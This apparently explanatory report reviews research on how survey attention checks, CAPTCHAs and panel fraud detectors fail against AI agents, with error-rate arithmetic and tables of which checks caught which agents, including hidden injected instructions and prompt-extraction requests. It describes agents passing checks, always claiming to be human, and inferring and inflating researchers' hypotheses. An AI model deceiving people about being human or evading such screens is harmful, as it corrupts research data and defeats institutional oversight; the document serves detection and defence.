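# Screens Built for Human Cheats and How They Fail Against AI Agents

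## What institutional screens check and what they assume about people

Institutions that deal with people at a distance rely on screens, which are checks they use to decide whether to accept a person, an account or a piece of work. A survey company slips test questions into its questionnaires. A website shows a picture puzzle before it opens an account, a university runs essays through text-matching software, and a bank asks a new customer to hold a passport up to a camera. The people who designed these screens had careless or dishonest humans in mind, and sometimes simple automated programs, but not AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that operates software itself. It reads pages, clicks and types in a browser until it has finished a task, which can be an entire questionnaire or job application.

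Survey researchers had long assumed that "a coherent response is a human response", as the political scientist Sean Westwood puts it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). Westwood built a program around a language model and assigned it an invented person to play, and it passed nearly every quality check he set. In one survey experiment, the program played an 88-year-old woman with three children and reported spending no hours at children's sporting events. The recorded reason was consistent with her other answers: "My children are grown so I don't spend time at sporting events."

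### Stand-ins for honesty, learning and identity

Those researchers wanted to know what people think, and a coherent questionnaire was the nearest thing they could observe. Most screens work this way. The institution cares about something it cannot see, such as honesty, learning or identity, so it measures a stand-in that used to go along with it.

University mathematics has a clear example. A lecturer who sets an integral has little interest in the integral. As *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) explains, correct working served as a proxy for competence, and the proxy held while the student was the only possible source of the working. Once a machine can produce the substitution and the integration by parts in seconds, the relation becomes

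student competence + AI assistance → observed performance.

The marker sees only the finished script, and a perfect one may come from a strong student who had no help or a weak student who had a lot.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, call this separation "decoupling" and point out that a piece of writing provides more than evidence. A student essay shows what the student knows, but writing it also teaches the student to build an argument. An oral exam can restore the evidence without giving the student that practice. Screens concern the evidence, and Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour observe that even an honest student's essay is now weaker evidence, because the reader knows that the student could have used AI.

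*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) helps explain why the stand-ins worked for so long. It describes two mechanisms by which an observable act can certify a hidden fact about a mind.

The first is costly signalling, an idea from economics and biology. Suppose a training place is worth 5 units of effort to anyone who gets it, and a convincing application takes a well-suited candidate 2 units and an ill-suited one 8. Only the well-suited candidate applies, so a good application is evidence of suitability. If AI lowers the ill-suited candidate's effort to 2, both apply and the reader learns nothing from the application. If AI merely halves the effort for both, to 1 and 4, a difference remains, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that the application then keeps some signalling power. But both candidates now gain by applying for a place worth 5. The application separates them only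 when the place is worth between 1 and 4. So even partial help from AI can break a screen when the prize is valuable, though the same screen still works when little is at stake.

The other mechanism is proof of knowledge, which comes from cryptography. In a sound protocol, someone who has the knowledge can always convince the examiner (completeness), and someone who lacks it almost never can (validity). An exam is a rough everyday version. A candidate with access to a capable model can give right answers without the knowledge, so the exam loses validity but keeps completeness. Honest candidates pass as they did before, so they see no sign of the problem.

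### The human limits behind the screens

Both mechanisms depend on facts about people. People get bored, and someone earning a dollar for a long questionnaire starts to skim. Survey designers catch this with attention checks, which *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising* defines as questions with an obvious correct answer. The most common kind is an instruction, placed among ordinary items, to choose a particular option. The study cites earlier research that found people who fail such items are also more likely to speed through the rest. A failed check is therefore decent evidence of inattention, although passing one is evidence only that the question was read, whether by a person or a program.

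People also copy when writing something themselves would take too long, and a plagiarism check can detect this. They have one face and one body, so they cannot sit two exams at once. They tire, and every further attempt takes more of their time. The underlying constraint is that people cannot increase their total attention, so whatever they give to one task is unavailable for others. Wojtowicz and DeDeo call this "one person, one brain".

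| Screen | What the institution wants to know | What the screen measures | Human limit it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention check | Whether the answers are considered | Correct response to an obvious item | People get bored and skim |
| CAPTCHA (a puzzle or background check meant to tell people from programs) | Whether a person is behind each request | Success at a small task, or human-like browsing | People tire, and each attempt takes time |
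| Proctoring (supervision of an exam, often by webcam) | Whether the candidate worked alone | What the camera, microphone and screen record | One body, in one place |
| Plagiarism check | Whether the author composed the text | Overlap with existing text | People short of time copy |
| Identity interview | Whether the applicant is who the documents name | Match between face, papers and live answers | One face and one body |
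| Written application | Whether the applicant is able and keen | Quality and fit of the text | Each application takes time and effort |

Several of these limits do not apply to an AI agent. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) observe in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* that researchers designed existing safeguards in online studies to handle inattention and misunderstanding, whereas agents are "inexpensive, untiring, and easily scaled". An agent also has no need to copy, since it can compose its own text with almost no effort.

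Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, argue that an agent cannot easily reproduce a human body and its eye movements in front of a sensor. They think such sensors can be fooled but expect this to remain expensive, which is probably the right claim to make. It gives some reason to expect that the screens in the table that depend on boredom or effort will fail before those that depend on physical presence.

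### The human-counterparty assumption

All of these limits rest on a simpler premise, that the other party is a person. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of this premise the "erosion of the human-counterparty assumption". The research group Gradient Institute wrote the report for Australia's industry department, and it was published there on 10 August 2026. It mainly concerns organisations that deploy their own AI agents, for instance to handle refund disputes. Such an organisation may build and test its agent on human customers and then find it dealing with the customers' agents, which leads to behaviour that nobody has tested.

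Giving agents a separate interface does not solve the problem, because no one can enforce disclosure, and an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for people. CAPTCHA-style challenges are the current way to establish that a counterparty is human, but Reid and colleagues describe them as costly and "increasingly defeated by capable agents". Their report is a risk analysis that gives no experiment to support this judgement, and CAPTCHA is the only screen it discusses in this context. Still, the reasoning extends to other screens, since an exam board or a survey panel that tested its screen only on people is in much the same position as the company with the refund agent.

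The presence of an AI agent does not necessarily mean fraud. Reid and colleagues also describe a payment service, launched in Australia in January 2026, that lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. A shop needs to know whether the customer authorised the purchase. Authorisation doesn't solve the problem for a survey researcher or an examiner, who needs the person's own answer.

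### Scripted bots, AI-assisted people and AI agents

A screen can stop one kind of participant and miss another, so the three kinds that operators often group together as "bots" need separating.

Scripted bots, an older form of automation, follow fixed instructions and do not understand what they read. In 2017 such bots flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with millions of comments on its net-neutrality rules. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use this episode to show how automation changes what a public comment is evidence of. In surveys, the standard defence was to ask respondents to justify an answer in their own words, because researchers expected free text to reveal bots that could tick boxes. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* describes this as best practice until recently, but language models undermined it.

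An AI-assisted person is a real participant who gets some or all of the answers from a model. The motive may be innocent. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) mentions people who use a model to translate the instructions or improve their fluency. An identity check will correctly pass such a person, because the face and passport are genuine.

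With an AI agent, the person hands over the whole task, though Rilla and colleagues stress that assistance and full delegation lie on a continuum with no clear cut-off. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between two kinds of agent. One completes a survey after a person gives it the link. The other would have to operate in a survey panel with no person involved, maintaining an account and a credible history while the panel company monitors devices and behaviour over time. Evidence that the first is possible does not establish that the second is. The distinction is sound, although one of the paper's authors works for Prolific, a panel company, and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in drawing it.

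People also still cheat by hand, and a puzzle that only humans can solve does not stop them. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports an investigation which found that apparent bots in surveys were people in other countries who knew little or no English and were answering for money.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran the same detection tests on several kinds of participant and found that detection rates varied widely. The tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of 211 people who took the survey in person, and flagged every response from commercial agents working under general instructions. They flagged 66.7% of responses from one commercial agent that had a human helping it, though a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure.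 They never flagged an agent whose designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on the survey. But that agent was slow and expensive, taking 22.5 minutes on average, against 8.2 for people, and costing $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues add that their tests may miss people who use a model only to supplement their own answers.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate, prevalence and flag rate

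Those results rule out talk of "the" accuracy of a screen. Four quantities are needed. The detection rate, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the share of unacceptable cases that a screen flags, and it can differ for each kind of participant. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that the screen flags by mistake. Prevalence is the true share of unacceptable cases among all cases, flagged or not. The flag rate is the share of all cases that the screen flags, and it is usually the only one of the four that an operator sees. An identity connects them:

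flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

The formula comes from medicine, where *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* applies it to imperfect diagnostic tests. The first term counts the correct flags, and the second counts the mistaken ones.

In an imaginary survey, 100 of 1,000 responses come from AI agents. The screen has a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so it flags 80 agents and 18 of the 900 people, for a total of 98 flags, or 9.8% of responses. A year later, agents supply 300 of the 1,000 responses and the detection rate has dropped to 28%. The screen now flags 84 agents and 14 of the 700 people, which is again 98 flags. The operator sees the same 9.8% flag rate, but the number of agents that got through has risen from 20 to 216. Reviewing the flagged cases by hand would not reveal the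 problem, because 84 of the 98 flags are now correct, up from 80 the year before.

An operator who knows the two error rates can turn the identity round and solve for prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the result, which in the terms used here is

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the first year this gives (9.8 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 10%, which is correct. An operator who still uses the old detection rate in the second year gets 10% again, although the true figure is 30%. If the detection rate falls to the false-positive rate, the denominator is zero and the flag rate carries no information about prevalence.

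A fall in the detection rate is a quiet failure if it produces no signal the operator would notice, as in this example, and a visible failure if it soon shows up in losses, complaints or a surge in volume.

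## Attention checks and other quality checks in online surveys

Most checks in a typical questionnaire test for carelessness. They are based on a rule of thumb, about twenty years old, that careful and coherent answers are good data. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) says this rule is no longer reliable.

### The careless respondent behind each check

An instructed-response item tells respondents to choose a particular option, which catches people who tick boxes without reading. In a typical version from *Data Quality Hub*, a site where researchers compare the quality of survey platforms, respondents must pick the leftmost or rightmost option on a five-point scale.

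Reading-comprehension items catch people who skip a passage. This matters in survey experiments, where the passage is often the treatment, so anyone who skips it has not received the treatment. One of Westwood's examples describes two programmes to fight a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. Under programme A, 400 people die. Under programme B, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Respondents then say which programme has the more certain effect, and anyone who read the passage can see it is A.

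Other items offer a claim that cannot be true. Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025), in *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, asked how often in the past year respondents had done ordinary things, such as shopping online, and included an item like riding a dinosaur to work. Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal charities, writes in its data quality plan that its attention checks target people who answer at random, rush, or tick as many boxes as they can to get through a screening question.

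Consistency checks ask for the same information twice. A survey may ask for age at the start and year of birth at the end, or repeat a question with the wording reversed. Faunalytics gives the example of asking respondents whether they tend to make decisions quickly and whether they tend to make them slowly. Someone who strongly agrees with both has probably stopped reading the questions.

Timing checks need no extra question. Researchers set a minimum time, because nobody could read the survey any faster, and sometimes a maximum. *Just Be Human* (2026), a study that used questions about cognitive biases to tell language models from people, excluded 86 participants: 29 had failed an attention check, one had finished in under 90 seconds, 43 had taken more than 15 minutes, and 13 had left the survey incomplete or recorded no answers.

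Researchers added hidden items, called honeypots, to detect scripted bots rather than careless respondents. These items are in a web page's code but do not appear on the screen, so an answer to one points to software that reads the code.

A more recent kind of check is a task too hard for most people, which a genuine respondent should fail. Martherus and colleagues call this a "reverse shibboleth", and one of theirs asked for a short program in Fortran, a programming language that few people now use. An ordinary shibboleth is a test of membership, such as a diagnosis in a survey of doctors that only a doctor could make.

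A failed attention check is weak evidence that a respondent is a program, because people fail these checks too. The Association for Psychological Science describes a dispute over a study that assumed respondents who failed attention checks were bots. A critic replied that people fail such checks at a similar rate. People's attention lapses even when they watch videos for fun.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

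Westwood's program has two parts. One reads the survey page and enters the answers. The other is a language model, which in the main experiments was a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model receives the age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state of an invented person, and it keeps a record of that person's earlier answers. Westwood drew the invented people at random, using probabilities based on US Census estimates.

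One researcher tested an AI agent on 20 attention checks from four published papers. Nine tested reading comprehension, eight gave an instruction to follow, two asked for a promise to pay attention and one required some reasoning. He ran each check 300 times. The agent made 10 errors in the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%, and made none on 18 of the 20 checks. It never endorsed an impossible or wildly improbable claim, such as having visited the moon or knowing the name of every museum. When a question asked directly whether it was a person or a language model, it always gave the answer reserved for people.

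People fail attention checks more often than agents do. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026), a study of how people and language models interpret contracts, recruited about 500 respondents through Prolific and used an attention check to filter out bots. The check removed 34 respondents, or about 7%. If agents fail such a check only 0.2% of the time, using it on a sample of 900 people and 100 agents would remove 63 people and probably no agents. The check would still remove inattentive people, but it would raise the agents' share of the sample from 10% to 10.7%.

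Westwood also tried six tasks that are too hard for most people, including a calculus problem, a translation into Mandarin and an exact quotation from the US Constitution. The program declined them 97.7% of the time. This result deserves less weight than the one on attention checks, because Westwood developed the program's general instructions on these tasks and on open-ended questions, then froze those instructions for everything else, including the attention checks.

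The program was less successful at hiding its general knowledge. When asked for the capitals of all 50 US states, it got 74.8% right. Westwood considers this unrealistically high for a typical person and a possible giveaway. The score varied with the education of the invented person, from 30.0% without a high school diploma to 95.5% with a postgraduate degree.

#### What a few responses can do to a poll

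Westwood calculated how few biased responses could have changed the results of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 biased responses would have been enough to reverse which candidate was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have moved the false lead outside the margin of error.

In a poll of 1,599 people, a lead of one percentage point amounts to about 16 people, so 17 extra responses for the trailing candidate would reverse it. Seventeen hired people could supply those responses, but AI agents are cheaper. Westwood estimates that an agent costs about five cents to complete a survey that might pay $1.50. Westwood acknowledges that the attacker would still need accounts on the panel and that the panel would have to select those accounts for the poll. Westwood also thinks that polls that sample home addresses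 or dial random telephone numbers are probably immune.

Agents can distort a result even when nobody intends harm. Westwood repeated a well-known experiment on whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike against a non-democracy than against a democracy. In an earlier replication with people, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% on a democracy. When an AI agent answered instead, the figures were 57% and 23%. The agent also guessed the study's purpose correctly in more than 84% of trials when asked. Careless people add random noise, which tends to hide a real effect, but an agent that infers the researcher's hypothesis can enlarge an effect or create one. Researchers also have less reason to look for errors in a result that confirms their hypothesis.

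#### Limits of the evidence

All of these results come from surveys by one researcher, Westwood, who did not send the program into a live panel. To save time, he generated the answers for the main experiments without the part of the program that operates a browser, although he demonstrated the complete process separately. The 99.8% therefore measures whether the answers would pass, not whether a panel company would have noticed something odd about the account or the device.

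Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, raises another objection in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*. He complains that Westwood never compared the program's answers with those of real people, which Westwood also lists as a limitation. The missing comparison weakens any claim that the answers look human overall, but it does not affect the pass rate, because an attention check has a correct answer.

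### Agents that people can get off the shelf

Westwood built his own program, which takes skill. In March and April 2025, Martherus and colleagues tested Operator, a commercial agent from OpenAI that is much easier to obtain, by having it complete a survey 100 times. It passed every attention check, ignored the hidden items and always said it was human when asked.

Several other checks caught Operator. It solved two of the three tasks meant to be too hard for people every time and wrote the Fortran program in all but three runs, whereas Westwood's program had refused nearly all such tasks. This type of check can therefore be nearly perfect against one agent and almost useless against another. The survey software also recorded that Operator pasted its written answers instead of typing them. Its sessions came from a narrow range of data-centre internet addresses, with nearly identical device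 settings.

A consistency check on age and year of birth could catch Operator only when it had no assigned identity. The two answers matched in just 28% of those 29 runs, but they matched in all 71 runs where Operator had a demographic profile to follow.

When the survey asked for a ZIP code, more than 80% of the answers were one of three famous ones, in Beverly Hills, Manhattan and central Los Angeles. A check on individual answers would have missed this pattern, since any one respondent might live in Beverly Hills. A check for overly fast responses would not have helped either, because Operator took 6.6 minutes on average, while the researchers needed about 2.5. Martherus and colleagues had no human sample, so they could not say how many honest people each check would wrongly flag.

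#### Nine agents and sixteen checks

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran a broader comparison using a survey about artificial intelligence that they had already given to 3,242 people in the United States. In January and February 2026, they had nine agent set-ups complete the survey 40 times each. Three set-ups were fully open, meaning that anyone can download the model and its surrounding software and run both on their own computer. Four were closed commercial products, and two combined a commercial model with open software.

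The survey contained 16 checks that an agent could pass or fail. Each of the nine set-ups failed at least one, but no single check reliably caught them all. The table shows how many set-ups each of the more informative checks caught.

| Check | Caught on every run | Caught on some runs | Never caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible checkbox | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Hidden instruction to mention a certain flavour of ice cream | 5 | 0 | 4 |
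| Record of attempts to paste text | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| reCAPTCHA (Google's automatic score for bot-like behaviour) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Question about a visual illusion | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Direct question about AI use | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Hidden request to reveal the agent's instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The invisible checkbox came closest to catching everything, but its detection rate ranged from 3% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up. The hidden instruction caught all five open-software set-ups on every run but never caught the closed products. Hidden items had also failed against Operator, a closed product that appeared to read pages much as people do.

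Different checks caught different set-ups, and three of them together would have flagged all 360 runs. The hidden instruction caught five set-ups on every run, the paste record caught two others, and reCAPTCHA caught the remaining two. This result is flattering because the three checks were chosen after the results were known. Rilla and colleagues also report these failure rates only for the agents, not for the people, some of whom may well have tried to paste an answer. Nor did they adapt any of the agents to the checks, as a determined cheat might. Even so, the result is a good argument for using several different checks at once.

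Price is unlikely to deter people from using such agents. The commercial models and products cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per completed survey, and the open set-ups cost only electricity once the computer was paid for.

#### How far the written answers were from human ones

Rilla and colleagues also measured how far each set-up's answers lay from those of the 3,242 people. For text, they used a model that converts a piece of writing into 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then compared the averages of the two groups:

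distance = √ [ sum over all numbers of (people's average − agents' average)² ÷ variance ]

On this measure, written answers separated agents from people far better than response times, mouse and keyboard actions or ratings did. The median distance for text was 21.11 for the open set-ups, 16.91 for the mixed ones and 15.96 for the closed products. The order reversed for behaviour, where the open set-ups were closer to human response times.

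Written text shows a larger distance between agents and people than ratings do, partly because the distance is summed over more numbers. A rating is a single number, whereas a text is represented by 1,024. If agents and people differ by half a standard deviation on a rating, the distance is 0.5. The same difference on each of 1,024 numbers gives a distance of 16, which is about the distance measured for the closed products. The text distances are still too large to be chance, since random variation among 40 runs would produce a distance of only about 5. But they are distances between group averages, and an operator has to judge respondents one at a time.

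### Judging respondents by what they write

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested that decision directly in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. They used three surveys completed between 2017 and 2019, before capable language models were widely available, so the original answers were certain to be human. The surveys had asked PhD students about their experiences, researchers about social media, and technology workers about mental health. They then produced AI versions of the answers in three ways: a model polished a person's own text, a model wrote an answer from the question alone, or an agent completed the entire survey while imitating a particular respondent.

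They measured six existing detectors of AI-written text by AUROC, a standard measure equal to the probability that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen AI response than to a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The best detectors scored 0.79 to 0.93 on answers that a model had written from the question alone. On polished answers, the better scores were between 0.55 and 0.74. Surveys that an agent had completed were the hardest to detect, with most scores between 0.50 and 0.65, which is close to guessing.

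This seems to contradict Rilla and colleagues, who found written answers the most revealing part of a survey, but the two studies used different methods. Rilla and colleagues compared the agents' answers with thousands of human answers to the same questions, and their agents were given only the age and sex of the person they were playing. Wang and colleagues tested general-purpose detectors that score each answer on its own, and gave their agents a detailed portrait of a real respondent to imitate. An operator who has many trustworthy answers to the same question is therefore better able to detect agents than one who runs single answers through a commercial detector.

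#### Pooling one respondent's answers

Wang and colleagues got better results by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. They used four simple measures: how much a respondent writes, how evenly, how closely the answers follow the questions, and how many optional questions the respondent answers. The agents were more diligent and more consistent than people, who write a paragraph about something that annoys them, two words about the next thing, and then nothing. The method therefore detects too much effort, unlike older checks, which were meant to detect too little.

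The method needs only five responses known to be human. For each of four measures, it calculates the median and typical spread of those five responses, then finds how far a new respondent departs from the median in the direction typical of AI. The respondent's score is the largest of the four departures, so an agent that behaves normally on three measures can still stand out on the fourth.

Pooling raised the average AUROC for detecting agent-completed surveys from 0.61 to 0.75. The 0.61 baseline is generous because it uses whichever of the six existing detectors did best in each of 12 test conditions, which no operator could know in advance.

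An AUROC of 0.75 is still far below what an operator needs. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the pooled method catches 27.7% of agent-completed surveys, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors. In a sample of 900 people and 100 agents, it would flag about 28 agents and 45 people, so most of the flags would be wrong. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 15 agents and 9 people, and miss about 85 agents. Wang and colleagues recommend using the score to select responses for human review, not as grounds for excluding people or refusing to pay them.

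The method also depends on having enough text. On the social-media survey, where the typical respondent wrote only nine words in total, it caught 10.5% of agents at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 15.3% for the existing detectors. Removing half of the open questions from all three surveys lowered the average AUROC to 0.655. Some AI-text detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language, but on the largest survey this method flagged them less often than native speakers.

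### Pictures and video

Since agents handle text so well, researchers have looked for checks that require sight. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) show that an image question may not test sight. They built a survey with one page of ordinary questions and one page of pictures, each containing an attention check. Three small, freely available language models that could not see images attempted the survey 600 times in total and passed both attention checks in every run they completed.

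The models could answer questions about pictures by reading text, because web designers attach written descriptions and meaningful file names to images. Panda and colleagues replaced the descriptions with neutral labels and ran the test again. The models still finished the survey, but their scores on the picture questions and the image attention check fell towards the 50% expected from guessing.

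Removing the image descriptions shuts out some genuine respondents, because screen readers for blind people rely on them. This defence also works mainly against models that cannot process images. Panda and colleagues tested three models that can. Two never finished the survey, but the third still did well on the image attention check after the descriptions were removed. All of these models were small enough to run on a single computer with modest memory, so the study provides little evidence about how stronger models would perform.

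Some researchers have therefore turned to images that mislead agents with vision. Rilla and colleagues used a drawing that resembles the famous duck-rabbit illusion but shows only a duck. People have little trouble with it, but a model that has seen the original many times may report the illusion anyway. However, the item caught only about 14% of runs on average.

#### The video check

A video check has produced much better results. In a comparison that included 240 agent runs, 98% of Prolific respondents passed it, but only 17% of agents did. Arbel and Hoffman cite these figures in a footnote to defend the quality of their own sample. The figures come from *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, an economics working paper by Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) that compares online participants with AI agents and with people who took part in a laboratory. The paper also circulated under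 the title *Mission Possible*. According to *Data Quality Hub*, which the same team runs, a short video shows four numbers one after another, and the respondent types them in.

If everyone in the Prolific sample was a real person, the check detects 83% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. In a survey with 900 people and 100 agents, it would flag 83 agents and 18 people, so more than four out of five flags would be correct. This is far better than any method based on written answers. But the 83% is an average over the agents that the team tried, and Westwood reports that his program coped with video and audio checks. A person who cannot see the video will also fail.

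It is becoming harder to assume that everyone in the sample was a real person. *Just Be Human* also recruited its human participants through Prolific, and it acknowledges that language models might have written some of the answers despite its quality checks. The comparison with laboratory participants is valuable because researchers in a laboratory can see who is at the keyboard.

Celebi and colleagues found high data quality on some platforms but not on others. They suggest that researchers first run a short study with many people and then invite only those who did well to the main study. This should remove accounts that agents operate all the time. It offers less protection against a person who completes the first study honestly and hands the second to an agent.

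### Account history and device signals

Companies that run survey panels accept much of the evidence that check questions fail to catch AI agents. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, writes that when his research team put real agents through a survey, the agents scored "at or above average human levels on nearly every quality measure". A researcher who kept only the best-scoring responses would therefore tend to keep the agents' responses.

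The companies reply that questions were never the main defence. Gordon calls attention checks, consistency checks and the screening of written answers "the bare minimum of fraud detection". A panel like Prolific has records of how long an account has existed, which studies it has completed, and which devices and connections it uses. If the company caught an agent, the account would lose its earnings and place on the panel. CloudResearch, a rival, requires a government identity document and a matching selfie before people can take surveys on its Connect panel, and also analyses their devices.

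Independent evidence supports part of this. In the study by Martherus and colleagues, Operator was detectable from its device settings and internet addresses in every session, although the study covered only one company's cloud service in early 2025. Westwood also agrees that panels which manage the whole survey are better placed to detect fraud than those which send people to outside survey software, but he points out that an identity check at the start does not guarantee that the same person completes the survey.

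The companies themselves report the best detection results. Gordon describes a test in which 125 people and five agents took the same survey, with 25 runs per agent. Prolific's check, which is based on how the survey is operated rather than on the answers, classified every case correctly. CloudResearch reports that it detected all agents and correctly identified more than 99% of people.

None of the 125 people was wrongly flagged, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, by the usual 95% standard. The people in the sample also had high approval ratings, which may make them easier to recognise as genuine than newcomers. The 125 agent runs came from only five agents. Rilla and colleagues found that a check often caught a given agent either every time or never, so repeated runs of the same agent add little information about untested agents.

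Outsiders have not been able to settle the matter. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports the objection that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not let external researchers use its checker. Gordon has invited Westwood to run his program against the company's checks, which would be a fair test if independent researchers supervised it.

CloudResearch has proposed a competition in which detection tools would try to tell 500 verified people from 500 AI agents in a live survey. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would judge the results and publish both the detection rates and the false-positive rates. The company intends to repeat the competition every three months, because a tool that catches every agent in one round may miss a new agent in the next.

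## How many survey responses involve AI: the conflicting estimates

Westwood showed that an AI agent can pass the usual survey checks, but this does not establish how many agents are taking surveys. Researchers cannot use the checks to count them either, because if agents pass attention checks almost every time, a sample of 1,000 with 300 agents will look as clean as a sample with none.

Researchers have therefore tried other methods, such as testing detectors on known agents, recording keystrokes and reading survey takers' chat histories. Their estimates range from under 1% of responses to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted and where, but some of it remains unexplained.

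### The dispute over contamination

An early claim that bots had already reached Prolific, a well-regarded panel, rested on response times. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) examined the distribution of response times in an experiment run there, including how it compared with a normal curve. They also checked whether the time on one trial predicted the time on the next. They found the patterns odd and suggested that bots might be responsible.

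In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), Chetverikov reanalysed the data and compared them with results from a similar task that people had done offline. Chetverikov found no reason to suspect bots and argued that developing one for a single experiment would not be profitable. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), Van der Stigchel and colleagues conceded that their markers could not establish the presence of bots, but they added videos of bots performing three standard kinds of experiment. They had made these bots through prompting alone, which weakens the argument about cost but does not support the claim that the original data contained bots.

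Westwood and Samuel Frederick audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI, and called the contamination "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues objected that the audit did not include its questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. They also saw no sign that Westwood and Frederick had used the known methods for discouraging AI use, so the reported rate was probably higher than a typical researcher would see. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the audit, rejected this reply in May 2026.

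Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood withholds his program's code. Their demand for disclosure is reasonable, but it also applies to a prevalence study led by one of them, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, because outsiders cannot examine the detector it used.

### Two comparisons of survey platforms

Chetverikov's comparison worked because it included participants known to be human. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea, writing a survey with 12 tests for AI and first giving it to 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because both people and agents passed them, and others because more than 16% of the people failed. If the team had used the second group of tests online without this comparison, it would have mistaken at least 16% of an all-human sample for AI.

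On each of the five remaining tests, fewer than 2% of the people failed, while more than 40% of commercial agents did. One test measured typing and pasting, one asked for knowledge that few people have, two hid an instruction in transparent text, and the last was reCAPTCHA. The team then ran the survey on seven online platforms. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 41.0% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 2.4% of the people tested in person.

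The 6.0% on Prolific is 12 people out of 200, compared with 5 out of 211 in person, and Zhang and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant. Tchernichovski and Jacoby read these results as "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms", which overstates the evidence for Prolific.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and six co-authors, 2026) made a larger comparison, with 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Its main detector, which Prolific developed, looks for signs that software is taking the survey. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Differences in data quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several times larger than any effect of agents.

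Prolific paid for the study. According to Retraction Watch, two of the authors work for the company and a third used to advise it, while the others say they received no payment from it. The company also has a financial interest in the result, since Bradley promises customers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* (2026) documents irregularities in data from Prolific and argues against leaving data integrity to even the most reputable companies.

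#### How Prolific validated its detector

The confidence in these low figures comes from the company's earlier test, in which the detector separated 125 agent runs from about as many people without an error. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that other methods in the same survey did worse:

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's detector | 100% | 0% |
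| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
| Three visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 30% | 15% |

Nobody watched the people in this test take the survey, so if one of them had used an agent that the detector could not detect, the test would have counted the response as correctly identified as human. The in-person sample of Zhang and colleagues does not have this weakness.

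Gordon and colleagues argue that even the flagged cases on MTurk were mostly not AI agents. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three AI chatbots that the team ran through the survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Such responses fit the older scripted bots that have troubled MTurk for years. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because AI agents can also give bad responses. In the validation test, the agent that Prolific's engineers had built failed attention checks at a significant rate.

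### Turning a flag rate into an estimate

A share of failed tests is not yet a share of agents, because some people fail and some agents pass. The correction introduced earlier allows for both:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For Prolific, the flag rate is 6.0% and the false-positive rate is 2.4%. If the five tests catch every agent, prevalence is 3.6 ÷ 97.6, or about 3.7%. If they catch 80%, it is 3.6 ÷ 77.6, or about 4.6%. The table gives estimates corrected the same way for all seven platforms in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and shows how many respondents failed the typing test. No in-person respondent failed that test.

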